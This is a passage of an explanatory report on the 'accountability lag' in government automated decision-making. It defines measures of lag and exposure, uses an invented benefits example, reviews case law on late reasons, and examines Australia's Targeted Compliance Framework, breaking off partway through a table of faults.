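# The accountability lag: the time between a state's first automated decision and its ability to explain it

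## What the accountability lag is and how to measure it

Public bodies use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, a home or a visa. The accountability lag is the time from such a system's first decision affecting a person to the date when the responsible body can reconstruct any such decision on demand. The lag can last months or years, or never end. Reconstructing a decision means establishing from records which inputs, which rules or model version, and which human steps produced it.

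In an invented example, Joan Pritchard receives a monthly housing supplement from a regional benefits office. One month the payment stops, and she gets a letter saying she no longer qualifies. When she phones to ask why, the clerk can see only a status code and a date. The software compared her income with a limit, but a monthly data update has since overwritten the income figure, and the supplier has changed the rules twice without keeping the old version. Nobody in the office knows why the payment stopped or has any way to find out.

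The software in Joan's case is rule-based, meaning people wrote the conditions and the program applies them. Other systems are learned: a program derived its way of scoring cases from past data, and no person wrote the conditions. Most well-documented cases, including Australia's penalty system for job seekers, concern rule-based software.

Either sort of system may issue the decision itself or only advise an official, and advisory systems count here too. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) define automated decision-making to include any process whose output a human decision-maker relies on in whole or in part. This definition is broader than that of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which keeps its stricter rules for decisions that software takes alone. The broader definition seems right because, as Loi and Spielkamp (2021) point out in *Towards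 Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, a risk score that only partly automates a criminal justice decision may deserve more attention than a fully automatic translation of company news. An official's signature also doesn't show that anyone understood the case. In the commentary *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI*, Santoro (2026) observes that the human reviewer often appears only at the end of the chain, after other people have set the system's objectives and constraints.

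### What the office owes, and to whom

In the 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a social relation in which an actor, such as an official or an agency, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Bovens narrowed the term in this way, complaining that people used it for almost anything good about government. Several later works on algorithms borrow from the article.

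The actor first informs the forum, which then questions the actor and passes judgment. Bovens insisted that the actor must possibly face consequences, because otherwise it is only providing information without commitment. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" to avoid excluding ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anybody but still get things put right. He also denied that transparency is enough, because an agency that publishes documents has not thereby submitted to scrutiny by any particular forum. Gualdi and Cordella, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2021), apply his definition to public decisions supported by AI, but consider only the formal mechanisms.

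The accountability lag is a breakdown at the informing stage. Joan's office may be legally required to explain its decision to a tribunal with full power to punish it, and still have no explanation to give. The tribunal can rule against the office for this, but it cannot find out whether the software misread Joan's income, applied the wrong limit, or was right to stop the payment.

The accountability lag measures how long a state lacks the capacity to explain its automated decisions. Loi and Spielkamp divide answerability into one party's capacity and willingness to reveal its reasons and the other party's entitlement to request them. An office that holds the records and refuses to release them lacks only willingness, and a court order could make it release them within a day. Willingness without capacity isn't enough either. In one of Loi and Spielkamp's examples, a public servant ranks job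 applicants with software that is unfit for the post. She was poorly trained and doesn't know the software is unfit. When asked for her reasons, she truthfully replies that the software's rating was the best she could do in the time she had. Loi and Spielkamp hold that no reasonable person should accept this as an answer.

### Three dates and a rate

Three dates describe the course of a system:

- $t_0$ is the date of the first decision with effect on a person.
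- $t_1$ is the date of the first contest, meaning any formal challenge: a complaint, an internal review, an appeal or a court case.
- $t_2$ is the date from which the body can reconstruct any new decision on demand.

The lag and the exposure, which is the number of decisions made during the lag, are then

$$L = t_2 - t_0, \qquad E = r \times L,$$

where $r$ is the number of decisions per week and $L$ is in weeks. Suppose that Joan's office makes 400 decisions a week and reaches $t_2$ 60 weeks after $t_0$. Its exposure is 400 × 60 = 24,000 decisions. If 30% of those lack usable records, the office can never explain 7,200 of them. It can explain the other 16,800, with work. Joan's is among the 7,200.

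Exposure counts decisions, most of which may well be correct, but for 7,200 of them nobody will ever be able to tell whether the decision was correct.

The formula deliberately omits the date $t_1$. Suppose Joan's complaint is the first and arrives in week 24, about when outsiders start paying attention. Starting the clock then would give a lag of 36 weeks and an exposure of 14,400, but would wrongly exclude the 9,600 decisions the office made before anyone asked.

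The lag starts when the agency first uses the system on live cases, even if that is a pilot before the official launch. If the agency can reconstruct decisions from the first day, the lag is zero. If it withdraws the system before reaching $t_2$, exposure stops growing but the lag has no end date. For a system still running without records, only a lower bound on the lag can be given. "On demand" needs a stated time limit, say ten working days, since otherwise an agency that needs a year of forensic work for each case would pass. The agency can date $t_2$ only by trying to reconstruct a random sample of recent decisions.

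The simple product also assumes a constant rate. When an agency phases a system in, exposure is the sum of the weekly counts. If Joan's office had climbed evenly from zero to 400 decisions a week over the first 20 weeks, those weeks would contribute about 4,000 decisions and the remaining 40 weeks 16,000, for an exposure of about 20,000. Lag and exposure can also rank systems differently. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a week and has a lag of 10 weeks has an exposure of 100,000 decisions, more than four times that of Joan's office with its 60-week lag.

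### Why reaching the date may not help Joan

The definition of $t_2$ applies to new decisions. An office that starts keeping proper records in week 60 can explain what it does in week 61, but it may not be able to explain what it did to Joan in week 22 if too few records from then survive.

Much of what is needed to explain a rule-based system's decision can survive by luck, even if nobody planned to keep it for that purpose. If the office still had Joan's income figure and the old version of the software, it could replay the decision by running that version on the same inputs and checking whether the payment stops again. This is impossible without both, and in Joan's case both are missing. With advisory systems, there may also be no record of how an official interpreted a score or whether she considered anything else, and a year and several thousand files later she is unlikely to remember.

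An office could write an explanation afterwards, but Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that whoever decides must in practice make the record when issuing the decision, because a reader cannot tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation. American administrative law reflects a similar concern. As Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that courts review an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not supply new ones. Brandes is an independent researcher whose own cases are items such as dataset labels, and he claims no legal standing for his scheme, so the paper is better read as an argument than as evidence about benefits offices. His argument about timing does seem to apply to them. It is strongest where the missing piece is a human judgement, and weakest where somebody else can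 rerun the software and check.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records may suggest that a problem lies in the wrong place. If Joan's office had kept its log of clerks' actions but lost the rule versions, an investigator could suspect the clerks but would have no rules to examine. The 30% in the example therefore refers to *usable* records. An office in this position would have to estimate the share by sampling old files and trying to re-derive each decision. When that fails, a note in the file is still worth having. On Brandes's account, a plain statement that nobody can re-derive the decision, and why, leaves a reader better placed than a false impression that somebody computed it.

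### Where the sixty weeks go

The delay consists of noticing a problem, reconstructing what happened, and acting on it, and each part has a different cause. Suppose these parts take 30, 18 and 12 weeks in Joan's office.

Noticing is slow because payments and letters go out as usual even when no record is kept, so nothing in the daily work reveals the fault. Cobbe and colleagues call the usual cause "unwitting opacity", meaning that the people who design, buy and run a system don't think to record the relevant parts of the process, perhaps because they don't know that anyone will need them. Joan's call in week 24 exposes the fault, but the clerk files it as an oddity. In week 30, after a handful of similar calls, a manager finally sees that the office can't trace any of its decisions.

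Somebody then has to work out what the system has been doing, and the knowledge is rarely in one place. In the survey of practitioners behind *Accountability Capture* (2025), 91% of responses named in-house staff among those who operated the organisation's algorithmic systems, 39% named other businesses, and 14% named outside government, public-sector or charity bodies. Many records were still manual. The survey covered organisations in general, so it is only a rough guide to what a public agency would face. Suppliers are a known obstacle for public agencies too, however. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not learn how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. The British government's guidance for public bodies, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023),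 includes advice for when a supplier is reluctant to share information because of intellectual property.

Explaining an automated decision requires examining the software, not just reading the statute. Gualdi and Cordella describe how an organisation has to simplify its procedures before moving them into code, since a fixed sequence of steps can't hold all the legal and customary considerations. Joan's payment was stopped by the rule in the program, which may differ from the one in the housing act.

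In the formula, acting means changing the system so that it stores a decision record, which is whatever the agency keeps about one decision at the time it is made. The lag excludes refunds, apologies and dismissals, which can continue for years after $t_2$, so it can close before people's grievances are settled.

### Three possible end points

Under this formula, the lag ends when the office itself can reconstruct new decisions. A stricter endpoint would also be reasonable, and it would change the measured lag.

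**The agency can explain.** With a rule-based system, an agency that can reconstruct a decision can nearly always explain it, for example by showing that an income figure exceeds the limit. With a learned system, reconstructing a decision may fall far short of explaining it. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the reasons for a frontier AI model's decision exist, if anywhere, in activation patterns inside the model that people cannot at present interpret. An agency might have every input and the exact model version and still be unable to say why the outcome followed. By the definition used here, that agency has reached $t_2$, but anyone who quotes its lag should add that it still cannot explain the decision.

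**The affected person has an explanation.** This is what Joan wants. For a whole system, the lag ends on the date from which every new decision comes with an explanation its recipient can understand. For an individual, it runs from the decision about her to the day she receives an explanation, and in Joan's case it has no end. Averages can therefore mislead, because a mean waiting time for everyone who received an explanation leaves out the people who never will.

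**An outsider can check it.** An office's assurance that its explanations are true has some value, but a forum will want to test it. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish accountability directly to the public, through open information, from accountability through auditors who see what the public doesn't. Cobbe and colleagues, following Bovens, list five sorts of forum: elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and civil society together with individuals. They add that information useful to one forum may not be useful to another, so the lag can end on different dates for different forums. A record that only the audited party writes, such as an agency's own files, cannot establish that nothing is missing. Brandes relies on this result, which comes from a study of claims about AI agents by Zhao and colleagues.

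Suppose that Joan's office can reconstruct and explain new decisions from week 60, encloses an explanation with every letter from week 70, and lets an auditor rerun cases from week 90. At 400 decisions a week, the exposure is 24,000, 28,000 or 36,000, depending on which of these ends the lag. They can also happen in a different order, since an auditor with access to the system may be able to check cases long before any claimant receives a letter that makes sense. This report uses the agency's own ability to reconstruct decisions as the default end point, because that ability is a property of the whole system and the more demanding end points depend on it.

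### Problems that resemble the lag

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine has done harm and nobody can fairly be blamed, typically because nobody could foresee or control what a learning system would do. Joan's office has no such gap, since critics can blame the director who chose the software and signed the contract, but Joan still has no explanation. The reverse also happens, when an agency has a flawless record of how a learned model came to harm someone but people still argue about whose fault it was.

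In the literature on data systems, *Decision Provenance* (2018) similarly treats apportioning responsibility for an event and determining who must explain it as separate parts of accountability. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reads Bovens's definition as implying a forward-looking responsibility to respond when the forum asks. The account concerns past conduct, but the duty to be ready to give it exists from the first decision. Gualdi and Cordella report a dispute over whether people are accountable for AI that they do not fully control. Because of this duty, an agency can owe Joan an account of what its system did even while that dispute remains open.

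In practice the two problems make each other worse. Loi and Spielkamp describe how responsibility spreads across users, managers and developers until it is hard to say who should answer for a decision, which scholars call the problem of many hands. An office that doesn't know whom to ask will take longer to reconstruct a decision, and without a reconstruction it is harder to say who was at fault.

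A complaints backlog is a queue of challenges to decisions that are waiting for an answer. An agency with excellent records and too few clerks can have a backlog without an accountability lag. Joan's office in week 10 has no backlog because nobody has complained, yet it has already issued some 4,000 decisions that it couldn't explain if asked. Hiring more clerks would shorten a backlog, but it wouldn't help them explain a decision when all they can see is a status code and a date.

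The accountability lag also differs from the time a legislature or regulator takes to write rules for a technology. A law can give people a right to an explanation without giving agencies the ability to provide one. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role. That right applies from the same date for every agency it covers, but the date on which an agency could satisfy a request depends on its own records and may fall years earlier or later.

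### Who publishes the figure

"Accountability lag" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, and no official body appears to publish the interval as a statistic. Public registers of government algorithms are the obvious place to publish it, since they already list individual systems.

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. The fields the paper describes include a system's status, a date, its capabilities, its data sources and its vendor, but none records when the department became able to explain the system's decisions. The paper's broader criticism is that the register offers visibility without giving people a way to contest anything.

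The Dutch register comes closer. The interior ministry's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (MinBZK, 2024) sets out its format, which has fields for the months in which an organisation started and stopped using an algorithm. The start month can serve as a rough $t_0$, but without the exact day, a count of decisions made at 400 a week could be off by up to about 1,700. The format has no field for $t_2$. The start month may also be missing, because no law yet obliges organisations to fill in the fields, according to the consultation version of November 2024.

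In Britain, public bodies that follow the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* publish a record of each tool when they pilot or deploy it, and the government requires central departments to do this. The record helps someone in Joan's position find out that the tool exists, but it describes the tool as a whole and is no evidence that the department could reconstruct her case.

Ombudsmen, audit offices and tribunals may well have the missing date, $t_2$, for particular systems, since they are often the ones who ask an agency to explain itself. For now, anyone who wants to know a system's lag has to reconstruct $t_2$ from whatever records these inquiries leave.

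## The difference between reconstructing, explaining and justifying a decision

Suppose a tribunal orders the office that stopped Joan's housing supplement to account for the decision. The office could reconstruct the decision from its records. It could explain the decision by showing, in a way its audience can follow, why the inputs led to the outcome. Or it could justify the decision by showing that it was lawful and that the reasons the office gave support it. An office may be able to do any one of these but not the others.

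### A log, a formula and a good letter

The office might replace its rules with a learned model that scores each claimant from several hundred pieces of data and stops payments when the score is above a cut-off. If the office logged every input, the exact version of the model and every click by a clerk, an engineer could replay Joan's case and get a score of 0.83 each time, but nobody could say why it was 0.83 and not 0.4. The office could reconstruct the decision perfectly but couldn't explain it. It couldn't fully justify the decision either, because it would have no reasons to put before the tribunal. Joan's lawyer could still use the log to check whether the income figure was really hers and whether the model used data that the housing act excludes.

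Now give the office a published formula instead. For a monthly income $Y$ above 1,000, the supplement is

$$S = \max\bigl(0,\; 600 - 0.5\,(Y - 1000)\bigr),$$

so it falls by 50 pence for each extra pound and stops at an income of 2,200. Any clerk can explain this. Joan earned 1,700 that month and should have received 250, but she received nothing, and the office kept no record of the income figure it used. The software may have read another person's income, or added two months together, or never applied the formula at all. The clerk can explain what the formula does with any income Joan cares to name, but can't say what happened in her case.

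In a last version of the example, the office has neither a log nor a formula. A year after the payment stopped, an official looks through what is left of Joan's file and notices that she once missed a deadline for confirming her address. The housing act lets the office stop a payment for that, so he writes her a clear and courteous letter giving the missed deadline as the reason. In fact the software stopped the payment because of an income figure and did not check her address. The letter gives a false explanation and does not reconstruct the decision, but it does supply a lawful ground for the same outcome. It justifies the decision only in a thin sense, because it shows that the office could have stopped the payment lawfully but does not show that the office did so.

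An office can also reconstruct and explain a decision it cannot justify. If the records show that the program applied last year's income limit, the office can explain why Joan lost her money, but it still owes her that money.

### Why the model is only part of it

A better understanding of the model would help only the office with the log. The other two offices have no model, and their problems come from what people failed to keep or chose to write. Cobbe and colleagues similarly argue that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, in the purpose somebody chose for it, in a designer's assumptions or in the way staff use it. Explaining the model also leaves the affected person to understand and challenge it, when she may care more about what the system is for and what it does to people. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*,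 gives the example of a refused benefits claim, where an explanation of the refusal may reveal nothing about biased data or a private vendor's influence.

Cobbe and colleagues instead propose reviewability, the property of a decision process whose records, from commissioning to outcome, allow others to review it. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which a court mostly asks whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but it requires officials to consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A court can test this without understanding how a model works internally, by looking at which factors the designer selected, which data trained the model, what information about the person was entered, and what output the official relied on. So the office whose score of 0.83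 cannot be explained could still lose in court, or win on some points, because of what its log shows.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers procurement, defining the problem and any assessment of the system's likely impact. Model building covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and the consequences of each decision, and investigation covers audit and disclosure. The framework is mainly for machine learning, though Cobbe and colleagues think it relevant to algorithmic systems generally. For a rule-based system like Joan's, writing the rules would replace model building. The stages matter because the cause of a bad decision can arise at a much earlier stage than its effect. Joan's office lost its old rule versions in daily operation, probably because the supplier's contract had no clause about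 keeping them.

They insist on records of what actually happens at the point of use. A manual is no substitute, since daily practice tends to drift from it. An office that "reconstructs" a decision by reading out its official workflow has only described what should have happened.

### Six ways of not being able to see

Cobbe and colleagues list six types of opacity. They take three from Burrell, using Danaher's names for them, and two from Stohl and colleagues, who studied how too much information can hide things. Cobbe and colleagues added the sixth, unwitting opacity. The examples from Joan's office below are invented.

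| Type | Cause | In an office like Joan's |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Somebody conceals the process for commercial reasons | The supplier won't show its rules |
| Illiterate | The reader lacks the technical knowledge to follow the process | The clerk has the code and can't read it |
| Intrinsic | Machine and human reasoning don't match | Nobody can say why the score is 0.83 |
| Unwitting | Nobody realised that the wider process would matter for accountability | Nobody kept the income figure |
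| Strategic | Somebody deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way | The office buries Joan in 4,000 pages of logs |
| Inadvertent | Somebody presents information badly without meaning to | The letter gives a status code and a date |

Unwitting opacity matters most for the accountability lag because it can permanently destroy information. If a supplier hides its rules, the rules still exist and a court may be able to order their release. If a clerk can't read code, the office can hire someone who can. But if nobody thought to record Joan's income figure before the next data update, no court order or expert can recover it, even though recording it at the time would have taken almost no effort.

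The missing information is often about the organisation. Engineers tend to log what the machine did, but they are less likely to record which alternatives a manager dismissed, how the office trained its clerks, or what a clerk saw on the screen when she accepted a score. Even the "complete" log in the first thought experiment might omit a manager's instruction not to override the model. An investigator would then see that clerks had repeatedly agreed with the model and take this as a sign that the model was good. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that researchers' emphasis on explaining models may add to the problem by drawing attention away from everything else that needs a record.

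Recording everything takes a great deal of storage, puts claimants' privacy at risk, and can give reviewers more than they can work through, which replaces unwitting opacity with inadvertent opacity. Cobbe and colleagues instead ask for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will review them. They think such records could substantially address intentional and unwitting opacity, but they make no similar claim for intrinsic opacity, which is the problem that methods for interpreting models are meant to address.

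Their paper is conceptual and includes no trial in a working agency, and they say that research on implementation is still necessary. They also concede that even good records may not give a definitive understanding of how a process works. Smith has a different worry, drawn from the legal scholar Waldman, that people may mistake paperwork for proof that an organisation obeyed the law. A full set of records makes it possible to reconstruct a decision, but somebody still has to argue about whether it was lawful.

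### Why courts distrust reasons that arrive late

Courts had a rule for people like the official with the good letter long before agencies used software. The American version comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that converted other holders' preferred shares into shares of the new company but made the managers give theirs up at cost plus 4% interest. It accepted that the managers had bought honestly and at a fair price, but its stated reason was that courts had already established principles forbidding people in a position of trust to trade this way.

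The Supreme Court found no such principle in the earlier cases. The Commission then defended the order on another ground, its long experience of what managers can do during a reorganisation. The Court agreed that the Commission had broad powers and might have justified such an order by that experience. But the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order, and the Court held that it must judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

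The opinion gives two reasons for this. Courts cannot review a decision unless they know the considerations behind it. And Congress had given the Commission the job of judging what was fair to investors, so a court that upheld the order on a ground the Commission never adopted would be making that judgement itself. This is why the Court treats agencies differently from lower courts. When a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court affirms the result, because it could have supplied the right reason itself and sending the case back would waste time.

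Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Commission's reasons were clear enough and that the Court was only making it use more words. He warned that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in a "quagmire of minutiae". Later events gave him some support. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result and gave a new, better explanation for it. The US Supreme Court upheld this decision against the managers in 1947, four years after its first ruling. Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent, wrote the opinion.

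Still, the second order was a new decision, and the managers could challenge the reasons given for it. Under this approach, Joan's office could reconsider her case and stop her supplement because of the missed address deadline. It would have to do so openly, as a new decision with a new date, and would still have to separately justify the months of supplement she had already lost.

A closer parallel to Joan's case is the English Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). Andrei Ermakov had asked the council for housing as a homeless person. On 18 January 1994 the council refused because it considered him intentionally homeless. It said that he had accommodation in Greece where he could reasonably have stayed, and that it was not satisfied that he and his family had suffered harassment there. By June the council admitted that this reason was inaccurate.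 Its principal homelessness officer then swore a statement giving fundamentally different reasons for the same refusal. A deputy judge took the statement into account and dismissed Ermakov's claim, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal. The housing statute required the council to give its reasons with its decision, and the council could not defend the decision with different reasons five months later.

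The rule is not absolute. In the passage that later judges quote most, Lord Justice Hutchison said that a court can admit later evidence to clarify the stated reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them. His examples were a transcription error, a word left out by accident, and unclear language. The Court of Appeal described the general test as "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". A public body usually cannot avoid a remedy by proving that it would decide the same way again. If the stated reasons are plainly flawed, a court should refuse a remedy based on later reasons only in very exceptional cases.

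A 2020 judgment published by The National Archives shows that a document's date can affect how cautiously a court treats it. England's social housing regulator had graded a provider, Inclusion Housing, as non-compliant, and the provider complained that the published reasons were little more than conclusions. It urged the judge to be sceptical of the fuller reasoning that the regulator produced during the case. The judge agreed that reasons offered after a claim has begun need special care, but he did not extend this caution to the regulator's internal decision logs and meeting notes, because staff had written them before the decision. He was willing to consider them so far as they were consistent with the published reasons, and he found the reasons adequate.

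Humans made all these decisions, which leaves open how a court would treat a replay. Although a replay happens after the event, it adds no new reason and doesn't depend on anyone's memory, so it seems much closer to a meeting note from the time than to the Westminster officer's statement. An official's guess about what the software probably did would be closer to the officer's statement.

### When the software writes the reasons

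If the problem is that reasons come too late, an agency might do well to have its software produce them while the decision is being made. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal disability benefits, does roughly this with its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes eCAT as a web application for documenting an adjudicator's analysis and ensuring that she considers all relevant policies. The SSA began introducing it nationwide in 2009, and the Inspector General's office reported that by May 2011 only the Texas site was without it.

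According to *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), disability examiners must use eCAT when they first decide a claim. Its screens and required fields take them through the five steps that the regulations prescribe. It uses their answers to generate a Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision and a key part of what judges see on review.

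eCAT's timing is excellent, since the explanation exists from the moment of the decision. In a second report of 2011, the SSA Office of the Inspector General credited eCAT with better documented determinations and a positive effect on the work of the office that hears appeals. Talbert objects that the software also determines which lines of reasoning an examiner can readily follow. If the law permits an argument but the screens have no place for it, the argument never enters the explanation. A court reading the file then cannot tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or never had the chance to consider it.

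Talbert's main evidence is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT, which stopped examiners from inadvertently using medical-vocational rule 204.00 to direct a determination. The agency did not change the regulation itself. The example shows that a software update can change how examiners apply a rule, but the word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake, and Talbert argues from the tool's design, not from a count of claimants who lost a good argument. He considers another case analytically stronger. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment software, one study estimated that releases fell by half.

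The inspector general and Talbert can both be right. An explanation from eCAT may accurately record every step an examiner took and still omit the steps the software prevented her from taking. To reconstruct such a decision, a reviewer needs to know what the examiner chose and what that version of the software allowed on that day. An administrative message to staff recorded the change to rule 204.00, but a claimant could connect it with her own file only if she knew the message existed.

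### When the stated ground moves

The US government gave little explanation for the student visa revocations of 2025. In March of that year the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", under which an AI tool would review foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government at first explained them by citing the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952. Later it mentioned only a criminal-records check, with no further detail. It gave the students no evidence and did not say how it was using AI in the decisions.

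Pamuk takes the change of ground from a 2025 report by Hartmann, and this account does not make clear whether the government gave a new ground for visas it had already revoked or gave different grounds for later revocations. A new ground for past revocations would be very like Westminster's statement of June 1994. Different grounds for later ones would be a change of practice and could be lawful. The total of 1,400 also does not show how many revocations began with the AI tool.

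A decision record could settle these questions for any one student by showing whether a flagged post or a match in a criminal database came first, and whether anyone looked at the match before revoking the visa. The government may well hold such records. If it does, its failure to explain the decision is a refusal rather than an accountability lag, but a student can't tell which from the outside.

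Pamuk doubts that explaining single decisions would be enough in any case. A list of the phrases that the tool treats as signs of terrorist sympathy would tell students what to avoid posting, but not whether the state should be judging them this way. Pamuk asks for a justification of the whole system, by standards that people have settled politically. This seems right about the policy, but it wouldn't help a student who needs her own record because the government revoked her visa over the conviction of somebody with a similar name.

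### Officials compose their reasons too

This may seem to hold software to a standard that people don't meet. An official can often see within a few minutes how a case is likely to end, and then writes reasons that support that outcome. Her letter may use standard paragraphs that a colleague drafted years ago. If every written reason is partly an afterthought, the distinction courts draw between reasons held at the time and reasons supplied later begins to look like a pretence.

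The judge in the Inclusion Housing case described a natural tendency to defend and bolster a decision under challenge, and that tendency probably starts before the claim form arrives. He did not measure it, so his remark doesn't establish how far officials' letters usually differ from their thinking. But the courts have never required an exact record of anyone's thoughts. In *Chenery*, the majority expressly said the Commission did not have to justify itself with "artistic refinement", only to stand by the ground it had given.

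A record makes that possible even when the reasons in it are tidier than the actual thinking. Westminster's second set of reasons failed because the January letter existed. If the council had kept no letter, the officer's statement in June might have looked like a frank account of the original decision, and Ermakov would have had nothing to challenge it with.

A decision record also contains details that nobody worded for effect, such as the income figure, the version of the program and the time of each step. If the log shows that the software never opened the address field, the official who blames Joan's missed address deadline will find that explanation hard to defend. Records of many cases are even harder to explain away. If 200 other claimants missed the same deadline and kept their payments, the deadline was probably not why Joan lost hers.

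None of it shows what an official was thinking. An official who accepted a score can write as though she had weighed the whole file, and a reader can't tell from the text alone. But if the log shows that she had Joan's file open for forty seconds before she signed, a two-page account of careful deliberation becomes hard to believe.

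## How the lag arose in Australia's penalty system for job seekers

Since 1 July 2018, Australia has penalised unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments and job applications, under the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework runs on a large, mostly automated, rule-based computer system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and is responsible for the system. Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties. Private companies under contract, known as providers, deal with most job seekers in person.

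Two bodies investigated the framework in 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies and is independent of them, published *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) in August. That report covers one power to cancel payments, while Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) covers the whole system. DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to find out whether the framework's decisions matched the law and government policy. Deloitte read documents, interviewed staff, examined the code, compared the framework with compliance schemes abroad, and mapped its processes to see where practice departed from the design. It concluded that it could not assure DEWR that the framework reliably operated as intended under law and policy.

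Deloitte's report warrants some caution because the work was advisory and did not follow Australia's auditing and assurance standards. Deloitte also had to reissue the report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and an inaccurate summary of a court case. The citation errors were related to its use of AI. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund but said the findings were unaffected. The citation errors don't change what the team saw in the code, but claims that the Ombudsman or DEWR also supports are more reliable.

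The accountability lag here starts in July 2018 and has no confirmed end. In mid-2025 Deloitte found that DEWR could not consistently reconstruct the legal or procedural basis for actions the system had generated, so the lag had by then lasted almost seven years. In 2023–24 alone, providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published in December.

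### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

A provider usually sets a job seeker's tasks in a job plan. If she misses one and the provider doesn't accept her reason, the provider records a demerit, which lapses after six months. Five demerits in that time can put her in the "Penalty Zone", where she starts to lose money.

| Event | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed task, no valid reason | Provider | A demerit, and possibly a suspended payment |
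| Third demerit | Provider | An interview about whether she can meet her requirements |
| Fifth demerit | Services Australia | An assessment, then the Penalty Zone if she is capable |
| First failure in the Penalty Zone | Services Australia | One week's payment lost |
| Second failure | Services Australia | Two weeks' payment lost |
| Third failure | Services Australia and the software | Payment cancelled, four weeks without money, and a new application |

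Three months without a failure return her to the start. Missing a job interview moves her more quickly towards a penalty.

A first cancellation normally depends on five demerits, two reviews of what the person can manage, and three further failures. A full explanation therefore has to cover ten decisions by two organisations, and a mistake in an early decision can affect all the later ones.

Cancellation took away four weeks of JobSeeker Payment, a sum that is small for the state but not for the job seeker. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported, the basic payment ranged from A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight, below the estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

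### Rules that nobody could trace to the law

DEWR gave Deloitte documents listing more than 370 business rules, the conditions that the software applies to each case. The documents did not consistently link these rules to the law or policy that authorised them. They also mixed rules about people with rules that programmers had added over the years to keep the software working. A reader could not always tell whether a rule came from Parliament, a policy officer or a programmer.

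In late September 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) found a fault in how software counted a deadline for job seekers. A job seeker whose payment stops has four weeks to "reconnect" with employment services, starting from the day she learns of that requirement. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the software counted 28 days from the notice of her original failure, so she had two days fewer than the law allowed. A tester whose rule just said "28 days" could easily have passed the software, because only the law specifies when the count begins.

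Deloitte also found no overall design document or system diagram showing the paths people take through the framework, the points where a person or a system makes a decision, and the law behind each decision. Without one, teams inside DEWR repeatedly confused the intent of the law, the content of the policy and the behaviour of the software, and they had no agreed reference for checking proposed changes.

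The same gap made individual decisions hard to explain. Staff had to work backwards from the software and its records to learn how the system had decided a case. This may work for one complaint, but staff could not rely on it to reconstruct any given decision on demand. Deloitte also reported that DEWR lacked reliable version control, so staff could not be sure which version of the rules had applied on a given day, which they needed to know to replay a decision.

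Like Deloitte, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found evidence of poor traceability. Before each release, DEWR tested its software against the business rules, but it could not show that it also tested the software against the law. Software that correctly follows a business rule will pass such a test even if the rule misstates the law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, DEWR conceded that law and policy had not been sufficiently translated into decisions and code, either at the launch in 2018 or in the changes of 2022.

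### Repairs that caused new errors

Frequent changes, made to follow new policy or repair old faults, made the system harder to manage without a diagram. Deloitte found that programmers had frequently used emergency fixes and hard coding (writing a value or exception directly into the program instead of keeping it with the other rules, where staff can find it). They often did not refer to the original design. DEWR had sound procedures for testing and approving changes but did not always follow them, and it sometimes skipped regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything else has broken.

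The Commonwealth Ombudsman's timeline lists four early faults, all in how people entered or left the Penalty Zone:

| Fault | Began | Found | Fixed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | July 2018 | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | 1,165, together with the next fault |
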